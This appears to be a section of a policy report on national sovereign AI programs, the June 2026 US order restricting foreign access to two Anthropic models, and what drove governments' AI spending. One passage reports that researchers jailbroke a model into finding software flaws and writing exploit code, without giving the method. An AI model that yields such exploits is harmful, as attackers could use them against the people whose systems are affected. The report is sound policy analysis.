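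The criticism that national AI programs are pursued for prestige applies least to those that adapt foreign models. If an adaptation raises scores in Burmese and Tamil and its main training run costs less than $40,000 in computing, it is good value even if only a few agencies use it. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the base for its national model, and a Ukrainian contributor to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* defended the choice, writing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box."

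Adapting foreign models works only while good base models remain available, both technically and politically. Rogoyski and Woodward, of the University of Surrey, point out that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, they could lose their fallback as well as their main supply. Washington could press a ministry in Singapore to stop using Qwen, even a copy the ministry had already downloaded.

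Training from scratch insures against this. Whether it is worth the price depends on how likely the loss is and what else would be available. In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Tera Allas (2026) argues that governments should ask which uses of AI justify the cost of sovereignty, and notes that countries usually have more alternatives than they fear. Base models currently fit her argument fairly well, since Singapore has used American, Chinese and Swiss ones within two years.

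A few well-run projects like Apertus therefore make more sense than one in every country. Apertus is already a base for one version of SEA-LION, so Swiss spending has given Singapore another option at almost no cost. A government has a much weaker case for training a slightly different 30-billion-parameter model with no particular users in mind, especially if it has no budget to maintain the model afterwards.

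## The June 2026 US order that cut foreign access to Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours, and they came back on July 1. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

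### Access before the order

Access to Mythos had been unequal since April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's explanation that the software industry needed time to prepare. But in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026), who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, recalled that foreign diplomats complained to him that the first partners were all American.

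Anthropic's June 2 expansion added partners from more than 15 countries. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the same day that they included the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions, as her ministry and the US Treasury had agreed beforehand (Financial Services Agency of Japan, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). The US government therefore already had some say over which foreign organizations could use the model. Canada's government also gained access in early June, and Anthropic offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiations.

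The US also issued an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. It asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for government testing 30 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

### The order and the dispute over it

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the launch. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

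The concern was a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon.

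Anthropic said the jailbreak was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models on the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also find them, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it also had some outside support. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter calling Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over rivals such as Kimi.

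The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use under US export rules to tell a single company that it needs a license for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the order. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet it applied to every foreign national. It's also doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests its members thought existing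 law did not. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### OpenAI's limited release and the return of access

The government partly eased the order on June 26. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). All the organizations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

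OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day, but only as a preview for a small group of American partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number at around 20 and reports that the government had approved them. Their employees abroad could also use the model, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Launches Its Most Advanced AI But Available Only in US*. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request and does not want this to become "the long-term default."

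The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended by July 8. A White House official then said of such releases that "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be legally true, since OpenAI had agreed to a request rather than received an export order. But customers abroad who turned from Anthropic to OpenAI in late June would still have been unable to get its newest model.

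The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company made several promises to the US government as well:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
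- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security;
- cooperation on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Foreign customers could still be cut off again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but many of Anthropic's foreign security partners had to wait for Mythos 5 while the company discussed their access with the US government.

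### Statements and money abroad

Politicians abroad reacted within days, but most of the money they could point to came from plans older than the order.

| Place | Announced before the order | Announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Technological sovereignty package (June 3) | Investment in Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund (September) |
| Britain | £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware | £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund (October) |
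| Canada | AI sovereignty plan (early June) | No funding clearly tied to the order |
| Japan | ¥1 trillion plan for a national model (December 2025) | Choice of Noetra to build it (June 30) |
| South Korea | Contest for a national model (2025) | Cybersecurity model (July) and frontier project (September) |
| India | IndiaAI Mission (2024) | No funding clearly tied to the order |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Stargate UAE and HUMAIN (2025) | No funding clearly tied to the order |

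The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Commission also opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that Europe now had to negotiate with the US government for a private company's product.

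National politicians used stronger language. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who range from the French center to the Dutch far right, among those calling for AI sovereignty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

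The EU's main plan, a sovereignty package, predated the order by nine days. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission hasn't settled how to finance it. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes the package as already meant to reduce dependence on the United States, and says the order reinforced European doubts about American reliability.

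The order barely changed the size of Mistral's September funding round, though it may have made investors more willing to sign. Nolan reported on June 16, four days after the order, that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. At that week's exchange rate, this was about €3 billion at a €20 billion valuation, close to the final terms of €3 billion at just over €21 billion. France's €655 million for AI also dates from June, though a government would normally need more than a few weeks to prepare a package of that size.

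Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance." In the House of Lords on June 16, the minister answering questions about the cutoff cited £1.6 billion of investment in sovereign AI, all of it already committed, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed training a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars," and the minister offered to write to him about it. The government's October package included credits for American models, so ministers evidently still thought access to them was worth paying for.

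Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on June 14 that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify," according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He compared the danger of relying on big AI models to the 2008 financial crisis, which he had seen as a central banker. His government had announced its own AI sovereignty plan about a week before the order, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI developer Cohere and had a commercial interest in the issue, called the cutoff a "massive wake-up call."

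Japan's government published a draft revision of its national AI plan on June 19 and the revised plan on July 14, less than seven months after the first version. The draft came only a week after the order, so work on it had probably begun earlier. Tech Jack Solutions, a business website, reports that the draft cited Claude Mythos as a reason for the early update, which suggests that the model's hacking ability prompted the revision more than the cutoff did. In response to the order, Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) urged the government to use a wider range of suppliers and secure a domestic AI base. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI responded sooner, advertising its new model, Fugu Ultra, as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," according to Inshorts' *Japanese AI lab takes dig at Mythos ban*.

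South Korea made the largest new commitment, with its cybersecurity model and frontier project, but the vice minister in charge attributed the change of approach to the Mythos preview in April, before the June order.

India and the Gulf states reacted much less visibly. Indian officials have considered telling critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models, but that would be a purchasing rule, not a new program. India had also moved closer to the United States in February by joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. The Emirati and Saudi programs depend more on American chips than on American models, and the order did not cover chips. K2 Horizon came out 12 weeks after the order, but MBZUAI had almost certainly started work on it before the order.

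### A safety measure or a warning about dependence

Some people defended the order as a reasonable safety measure. In the House of Lords debate, one peer said that the US government had acted urgently on a security flaw with the laws it had, and had no "sinister or hidden agenda." He noted that American companies lost access too. Mike Britton, an executive at the security company Abnormal AI, thought limiting Mythos to vetted American organizations was "actually the right model," according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power that month.

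The order's defenders have a point that officials can't wait for a new law if a model really does help attackers break into power grids or banks. The later request to OpenAI also weakens the suspicion that the administration acted only out of hostility to Anthropic, which was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court.

But nationality was a poor test for this danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while the order as written barred foreign hospitals, banks and the allied agencies that defend against attacks. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Daiwa's analysts add that Chinese open models could reproduce many of the same abilities, so cutting off one supplier would do little. A temporary withdrawal for everyone, with a published reason and criteria for ending it, would have addressed the safety concern better.

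People abroad mostly discussed the order as a problem of dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the order, finds that the international reaction was mainly to the American "kill switch" rather than to dangerous capabilities. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they depended on US technology but had "never quite felt" the consequences. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that someone else could unplug.

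The order proved that the risk is real, but not that every country needs its own model. Wachter preferred smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries to a race with the United States. Carney proposed diversification, which works only if the suppliers are subject to different governments. A company using both Anthropic and OpenAI was still exposed to US government decisions. Chinese open-weight models would have avoided that exposure, but Lord Tarassenko warned Britain against relying on them, and a locally held copy of Mistral's model would have been much weaker than Fable 5.

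### The order as evidence

The order is unusually good evidence of why governments fund their own AI, because it changed only foreign access to the models. A frontier release normally changes both what the technology can do and how much a country stands to lose without it. Fable 5 was the same model on June 13 as on June 11, so a new capability can't explain any program a government started because of the order.

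The order's suddenness also makes it easier to tell which programs responded to it. Ten days earlier Anthropic had been extending access to allies, so few foreign officials can have planned for a total cutoff, and a program announced before June 12 can't be a response to it. The order applied to Britain, Canada and Japan as strictly as to China, so the allies' reactions show how governments respond when even a close alliance doesn't guarantee access.

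The comparison is imperfect because ministers who asked for money in July could have been responding to something other than the cutoff. Fable 5 had been released only three days before the order, and governments had been worried about Mythos since April. By citing a jailbreak, the US government also drew attention to how the model might be misused.

The cutoff was also mild. It lasted less than three weeks, and few organizations could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. Opus 4.8 and other Claude models remained available throughout, so most customers could fall back on a somewhat weaker model. Losing every American model for a year would be far more serious and might lead governments to spend much more.

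Budgets also move slowly, so the lack of new money in most countries is only weak evidence that the order had little effect. CNAS last updated its count at the end of June, much too early to show any effect. South Korea's parliament did not approve the frontier project's money until December 2, and DigiconAsia reports that negotiations on the EU's proposals should take 18 to 24 months, so they would end in late 2027 at the earliest. Kerry compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which came out when Kerry was running the Commerce Department. The United States changed its rules within about a year, but European distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to America.

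## Whether foreign releases caused the programs

ChatGPT's release doesn't allow as clear a comparison as the June 2026 order, because ChatGPT reached most of the world at once, leaving no similar group of countries without it. The evidence on whether ChatGPT and its successors caused the sovereign AI programs is therefore limited to dates, budgets and what officials said at the time.

A release caused a program if, without the release, the government would not have started the program, or would have started it later, spent less on it or built something different. The claim that a release created a program is the strongest of these and the hardest to prove. It is easier to show that a release sped up a program, which can still matter a great deal in a field that changes every few months.

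A foreign release didn't cause a program if it only changed how the government described it. In February 2023, South Korea's finance minister presented a planned data center for Korean-made AI chips as groundwork for services like ChatGPT (Asia Business Daily, 2023). But the science ministry had been promoting such chips since at least June 2022 (Smart City Korea, 2022), so ChatGPT probably had little influence on the plan.

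### Timing

In the table below, "by timing" means that the link rests on dates and not on an official's statement.

| Case | Earlier effort | Release cited | Delay before money was committed | Most plausible route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Falcon | Noor (April 2022) | None | Work began before ChatGPT | None |
| UAE: K2 Think | Falcon, Jais | Qwen2.5 and R1, as inputs | Not published | Enablement |
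| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | National strategy (2020), ALLaM | None | 29 months after ChatGPT | Unclear |
| France: Mistral | National strategy (2018), BLOOM | ChatGPT, by timing | 6 months | Demonstration, to investors |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | Bhashini (July 2022) | ChatGPT, by timing | 15 months | Demonstration |
| India: call for models | IndiaAI Mission | R1 | 10 days, with no new money | Demonstration, enablement |
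| Japan: cloud subsidies | ABCI, Fugaku | ChatGPT, by timing | 6 months | Demonstration |
| Japan: Noetra | GENIAC | No single release | Not applicable | Dependence, in part |
| South Korea: large-model plan | HyperCLOVA (2021) | ChatGPT | 4 months | Demonstration |
| South Korea: GPUs and contest | Large-model plan | R1 | 3 months | Demonstration |
| South Korea: frontier project | Contest | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 months | Demonstration, dependence |
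| Singapore: SEA-LION | General AI research | GPT-4 and Llama | 9 months after GPT-4 | Demonstration, then enablement |

A very short delay between a foreign release and a national program is weak evidence that the release caused the program, because it usually means the plan already existed. India's call for models is an example. Two days after R1's release, the ministry was already opening suppliers' price bids for the GPUs, according to the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). The GPU plan dates back to at least October 2023, when a minister described a public-private platform that would supply GPUs to start-ups and researchers, according to Inc42's *Govt To Support Development Of AI Chips Under Semicon India Initiative*.

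South Korea moved even faster in 2016. According to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, the government announced 1 trillion won ($863 million) for AI two days after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. The president credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading the country that AI mattered. The shock may well have won over the public and the finance ministry, but officials are unlikely to have designed the whole program in two days.

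A program announced three to fifteen months after a foreign release is more convincing evidence that the release prompted it, because a government needs roughly that long to prepare a budget and get it approved. After two years or more, too many other things have happened for the timing to be strong evidence.

Causes can be hard to separate even when events are only days apart, as they were in January 2025. The Biden administration announced caps on chip exports to most countries on January 13. DeepSeek's R1 came out on January 20, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and the next day American companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* reports that Choi Sang-mok, then South Korea's acting president, spoke in February of both the "DeepSeek shock" and enormous American and European investment plans. A program that began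 that spring could have been a response to any of these.

### What officials said

Some officials cited a specific release. In March 2023, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the country had to pool public and private resources because foreign companies were launching services like ChatGPT, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Shock Brought by ChatGPT... Government Launches National Response*. He also said earlier policies on data, computing and research had laid the foundation.

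At the same meeting, the head of Kakao Enterprise, who was asking the government for GPUs, warned that foreign companies might help Koreans at first and later raise their prices beyond what Koreans could pay. He made this argument about dependence little more than three months after ChatGPT's release, long before the US government cut anyone off from a model.

Officials have an incentive to mention a famous release because it helps them get money or defend past spending. NDTV's *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison* reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, answered doubts about the size of his program by comparing it to DeepSeek's frugal approach. R1 gave him an argument for a budget that the cabinet had approved ten months earlier. His statement that officials had already worked on a framework for 18 months is more credible evidence about what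 caused the program, because it gives R1 a smaller role.

The explanation given for a program can also change later. When South Korea announced its "World Best LLM" project in February 2025, a ministry official said that companies were taking too long by developing models separately, according to Asia Business Daily's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models*. The newspaper's January 2026 retrospective instead described the project as the government's response to DeepSeek. Both explanations may be true, since DeepSeek would explain why the government acted that month and the companies' separate efforts would explain why it chose a joint project.

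Chavez (2024) writes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that ChatGPT triggered a global race to develop generative AI. He finds that governments building models most often say they want to protect their languages, but some also fear losing access to foreign models. Australia's national science agency, for example, suggested that domestic models might be necessary if foreign ones were "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way." Such statements are good evidence of what governments worry about, but they don't show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

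### Programs older than ChatGPT

Every large program in the table had some predecessor before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT did not create the wish for domestic AI. Germany's 2018 strategy called for AI "Made in Germany," and Vietnam's 2021 strategy aimed to make the country a center for AI innovation, according to Chatham House. South Korea's 2018 plan aimed partly to reduce foreign dependence gradually, OpenGov Asia reports.

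Most national AI strategies from before ChatGPT paid for research, training and general computing. Only a few governments were supporting large language models before ChatGPT, but far more were doing so within two years of its release. This change in what governments built is stronger evidence that ChatGPT had an effect than the earlier strategies are that it didn't.

The older language models may also have followed a foreign release, GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. VentureBeat's *Naver's large language model is powering shopping recommendations* shows that Naver promoted HyperCLOVA by comparing its size and Korean training data with GPT-3's. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* lists HyperCLOVA among nine models similar to GPT-3.

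Cottier also gives a rare numerical estimate of how much a release can speed up other developers. His best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. The range is wide because he could not separate the effect of the publication from the effects of later publicity or inside information. The estimate concerns two rich companies that already knew how to train such models, so it can't be applied directly to governments, but it suggests that a release may speed up capable developers by months rather than years.

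A program that began before ChatGPT is therefore not necessarily independent of foreign releases. It shows only that ChatGPT wasn't what started it.

### Budgets after particular releases

South Korea gives the best view of how spending changed, because its announcements go back to 2016.

| Date | Recent event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo match | 1 trillion won |
| May 2018 | None comparable | 2.2 trillion won, for a plan running to 2022 |
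| April 2023 | ChatGPT | 390 billion won for 2023 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 1.9 trillion won on top of the 2025 budget |
| Budget for 2026 | New president | About 9.9 trillion won |

These figures cover different things. For example, the 2023 amount was only for large models, while the 2018 and 2026 amounts were for AI generally. Still, the 2018 plan comes to about 440 billion won a year if spread over five years, so the 2023 plan was not an obvious break with earlier spending. The 2023 plan also included 265.5 billion won for basic research that ran from 2022 to 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI*, so part of the response to ChatGPT had started before ChatGPT was released.

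The increase after R1 was much larger. Netmanias' *Korea secures 1.9 Trillion KRW in Supplementary Budget for AI Sector* (2025) breaks it down into 1.63 trillion won for computing, 214 billion for developing models, and smaller sums for training people and supporting Korean chips. The government had already planned to publish a computing strategy by the end of March and broadened it because of DeepSeek, so R1 probably enlarged this program rather than creating it.

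The next increase followed President Lee Jae-myung's campaign promise of large AI investment, so it can't be credited to R1. The election may have mattered as much as any model. Asia Business Daily's *The World Is Paying Attention to Korea's AI Potential and Capabilities* reports that the government's AI budget for 2026 was about three times that of 2025.

India's budget shows no such jump after R1. The call for models used money from the 2024 mission, whose total did not change. A parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha, 2025) later listed the mission first among the government's steps to develop "sovereign AI capabilities." The "sovereign" label was partly new, although the cabinet had already included "tech sovereignty" among the mission's aims.

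### Why the CNAS count can't settle the question

The steep rise in the CNAS index is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect than it looks. CNAS starts its count in December 2022, so the index can't show whether growth sped up after ChatGPT or continued an earlier trend. The French supercomputer Jean Zay, for instance, could qualify only through its later AI upgrades.

The index also measures how governments describe their projects, because CNAS counts only those with an explicit strategic aim and records a quotation stating the national interest for each. Suppose two countries each buy 500 GPUs for their universities. One minister says the chips will reduce dependence on foreigners, and the other says they will help scientists. Only the first purchase clearly meets the test. If more ministers describe their purchases in strategic terms, the count will rise even if nobody buys more chips.

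The project dates in the index also make it harder to credit ChatGPT alone. Half of the index's 184 projects date from July 2025 or later, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Slow budgeting explains some of that delay, but R1, American tariffs and the example of other countries could all have contributed.

A better count would include all public spending on AI computing and language models since about 2018, whatever governments called it. Stanford HAI's data begin that year but cover only public AI supercomputers.

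### Export controls

American chip controls are one of the main rival explanations for the programs. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, and later required licenses for sales to the Gulf states. The diffusion rule, announced in January 2025, would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. Governments could have concluded from these controls alone that the United States was willing to withhold computing power.

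U.S. chip export controls clearly affected the Gulf programs, where access to chips shaped the choice of partners. They explain other countries' programs less well. The diffusion rule exempted Japan and South Korea, which later planned some of the largest programs, while India faced a cap and barely changed its budget. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

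Controls can also delay the programs they encourage. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that American restrictions on NVIDIA chips delayed Kazakhstan's first AI supercomputer.

The first chip controls did not depend on ChatGPT and would have worried some governments even without it. But powerful AI models were a large part of the reason for the diffusion rule, which limited chips worldwide.

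### NVIDIA's campaign

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI." He repeated the message at a government summit in Dubai in February 2024, and NVIDIA launched its sovereign AI initiatives the same month. Meinhardt and colleagues call Huang and NVIDIA a primary driver and beneficiary of the term "sovereign AI."

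NVIDIA had plenty to gain from sovereign AI programs. They reportedly account for about $30 billion of its revenue, or 14 percent. By June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories" (ready-made AI data centers) in 25 countries. These sales also make it less dependent on a few large American cloud companies, some of which are designing their own chips.

The pattern of projects fits this explanation. According to CNAS, infrastructure and model projects grew at similar rates until mid-2024, when infrastructure began to pull ahead. A chip company's offer of complete data centers explains that shift, whereas the release of ChatGPT gives no particular reason for it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues more generally that AI companies helped shape the priorities of sovereign AI and then learned to sell products that met them.

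But NVIDIA's campaign came too late to have started the major programs. France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UAE had all committed money or built models by the end of 2023. McKay reports in *NVIDIA CEO Makes Case for Sovereign AI at World Governments Summit* that the UAE's AI minister, who shared the stage with Huang in Dubai, agreed with him and said the country was already moving aggressively.

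NVIDIA cares less about the word "sovereign" than about making the sale. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the Dubai event, originally had the headline "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI." By August 2026 NVIDIA had dropped "sovereign" from the headline but kept Huang's advice that countries should own "the production of their own intelligence."

NVIDIA's campaign probably increased the number of data centers and certainly spread the term "sovereign AI". It would have had far less success without ChatGPT, because few ministers would have seen why they needed thousands of GPUs.

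### Distrust of the United States

CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) attributes the appeal of sovereign AI in significant part to unease about American policy, including tariff disputes and tensions within alliances. The dates fit this explanation well, since governments added more projects in the second half of 2025, after Trump's tariffs, than in any other six-month period.

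The distrust also has a legal basis that predates ChatGPT. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. Chatham House describes growing concern about the law among US allies. In November 2025, a Canadian government paper warned that such demands put the country's control over its data at risk.

Distrust alone would have led governments to buy domestic cloud services or encrypt their data, as some did before 2022. It became a reason to build AI models only once those models seemed important. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise argues that dependence on foreign-controlled models is a serious security exposure if frontier AI becomes important for defending critical infrastructure.

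A simple formula shows how the two causes combine:

expected loss = value of foreign AI × chance of losing access

Suppose that a release raises the value of foreign AI to a country from 10 to 40, and that a change in American policy raises the chance of losing it from 5 to 20 percent. The expected loss rises from 0.5 to 8. Either change alone would have raised it only to 2, so most of the increase comes from the combination, and there is no single correct way to divide the increase between the release and the policy change.

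### Older reasons to build at home

European digital-sovereignty policy began well before the foreign releases. The EU and its member states set up EuroHPC, a joint program for buying supercomputers, in 2018. Germany and France presented Gaia-X, a plan for a European network of cloud services, in 2020. EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna opened six days before ChatGPT was released, so Europe would have had large public computers without the foreign releases. Italian developers later used Leonardo to train a language model.

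Foreign releases changed what Europeans wanted from AI models. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the speed and potential impact of AI widened existing concerns about digital sovereignty and made them more urgent. This fits the French and German cases well, because both governments added AI models to sovereignty concerns that already included chips and cloud services.

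Language and culture also gave governments reasons to act that didn't depend on foreign releases, as Bhashini and Noor show. But a foreign chatbot can make weaknesses in handling local language and culture much easier to see. Naver, in Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, cites an estimate that processing Korean with GPT-4 cost 347 percent more than processing English. It also says ChatGPT invented a story about King Sejong, who ruled Korea in the 15th century, throwing a MacBook.

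Chavez writes that Taiwan's government started a $7.4 million project called TAIDE in 2023, partly to counter Chinese chatbots, which by law must follow "core socialist" values. The danger became clear that year when a separate model from Taiwan's national academy was asked about National Day and answered October 1, which is China's. Foreign releases also made the project affordable, because TAIDE's developers used Meta's Llama as their base.

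Ordinary industrial policy may be the most underrated explanation. Governments that subsidize batteries and computer chips would probably have subsidized AI anyway. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which surveyed the leading models as of September 2022, judged that foreign developers had probably acted for commercial reasons and national prestige. The governments of South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia have long backed industries they expected to grow. That habit does not depend on any release, but ChatGPT's commercial success, rather than the habit, explains why so many governments chose large language models after 2022.

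### How strong the case is

There is strong evidence that releases made programs start sooner or grow larger through the demonstration route. ChatGPT probably had this effect in Japan and on Mistral's investors, and R1 almost certainly had it in South Korea. There is only weak evidence that either release created a national program from nothing.

The clearest evidence is that foreign releases helped make the programs possible, because developers usually say which model they used. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 23 of the 40 model projects with a disclosed approach build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Without those weights, most of the 23 would have been smaller, worse or much more expensive. Some would still have existed, since Singapore trained its first small models from scratch.

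Dependence on foreign models is the most common explanation in recent speeches, but the evidence that it has affected funding is only moderate. South Korea's frontier project is the strongest example, but officials there were reacting both to what Mythos could do and to who could use it. This explanation also relies more than the others on US policy, because a better foreign model becomes a threat only if someone might withhold it.

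The judgments differ by country:

| Countries | Effect of foreign releases | Confidence | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Did not start the program, may have enlarged it | High on the start, low on the size | TII's spending plans from before December 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia | Supplied a base for some models, no other clear effect | Low | Records of why the state created HUMAIN |
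| France | ChatGPT sped up Mistral, but state policy is older | Moderate | Proof that Mistral's founders had investors before ChatGPT |
| India | ChatGPT probably prompted the model program, and R1 affected the timing of the call | Moderate | Plans for a national model from before ChatGPT |
| Japan | ChatGPT sped up the subsidies, but no single release explains Noetra | Moderate | METI's budget requests from mid-2022 |
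| South Korea | R1 enlarged the GPU purchase, and Mythos helped start the frontier project | High for R1, moderate for Mythos | Drafts of the computing plan from before R1, and the records that parliament requested in October 2026 |
| Smaller programs that adapt models | Open weights largely determined what they built | High | Similar projects that succeeded without an open base |
| Countries that joined since 2025 | Some effect, mixed with NVIDIA's sales and distrust of the US | Low | Budgets from before their governments adopted the term |

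A consistent record of public AI spending since 2018 would do the most to change these judgments. If spending grew at the same rate before and after ChatGPT, the case for demonstration would be much weaker. The case would be much stronger if spending rose sharply a few months after several releases, in countries with no election or trade dispute at the time.

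## How many frontier developers the programs have added, and why the number matters

Sovereign AI programs have added no frontier developers by the strictest measures, and one or two by looser ones. The count depends on whether "near the frontier" is defined by a model's scores, the computing power used to train it, or how long ago another developer had a model as good.

### Counting by capability

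Artificial Analysis' general index now combines nine tests. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. The table shows version 5 scores for leading models from several developers in October and November 2026. The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the next two from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the scores for the Chinese models from Artificial Analysis (2026). Mistral's score comes from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model designs.

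| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |

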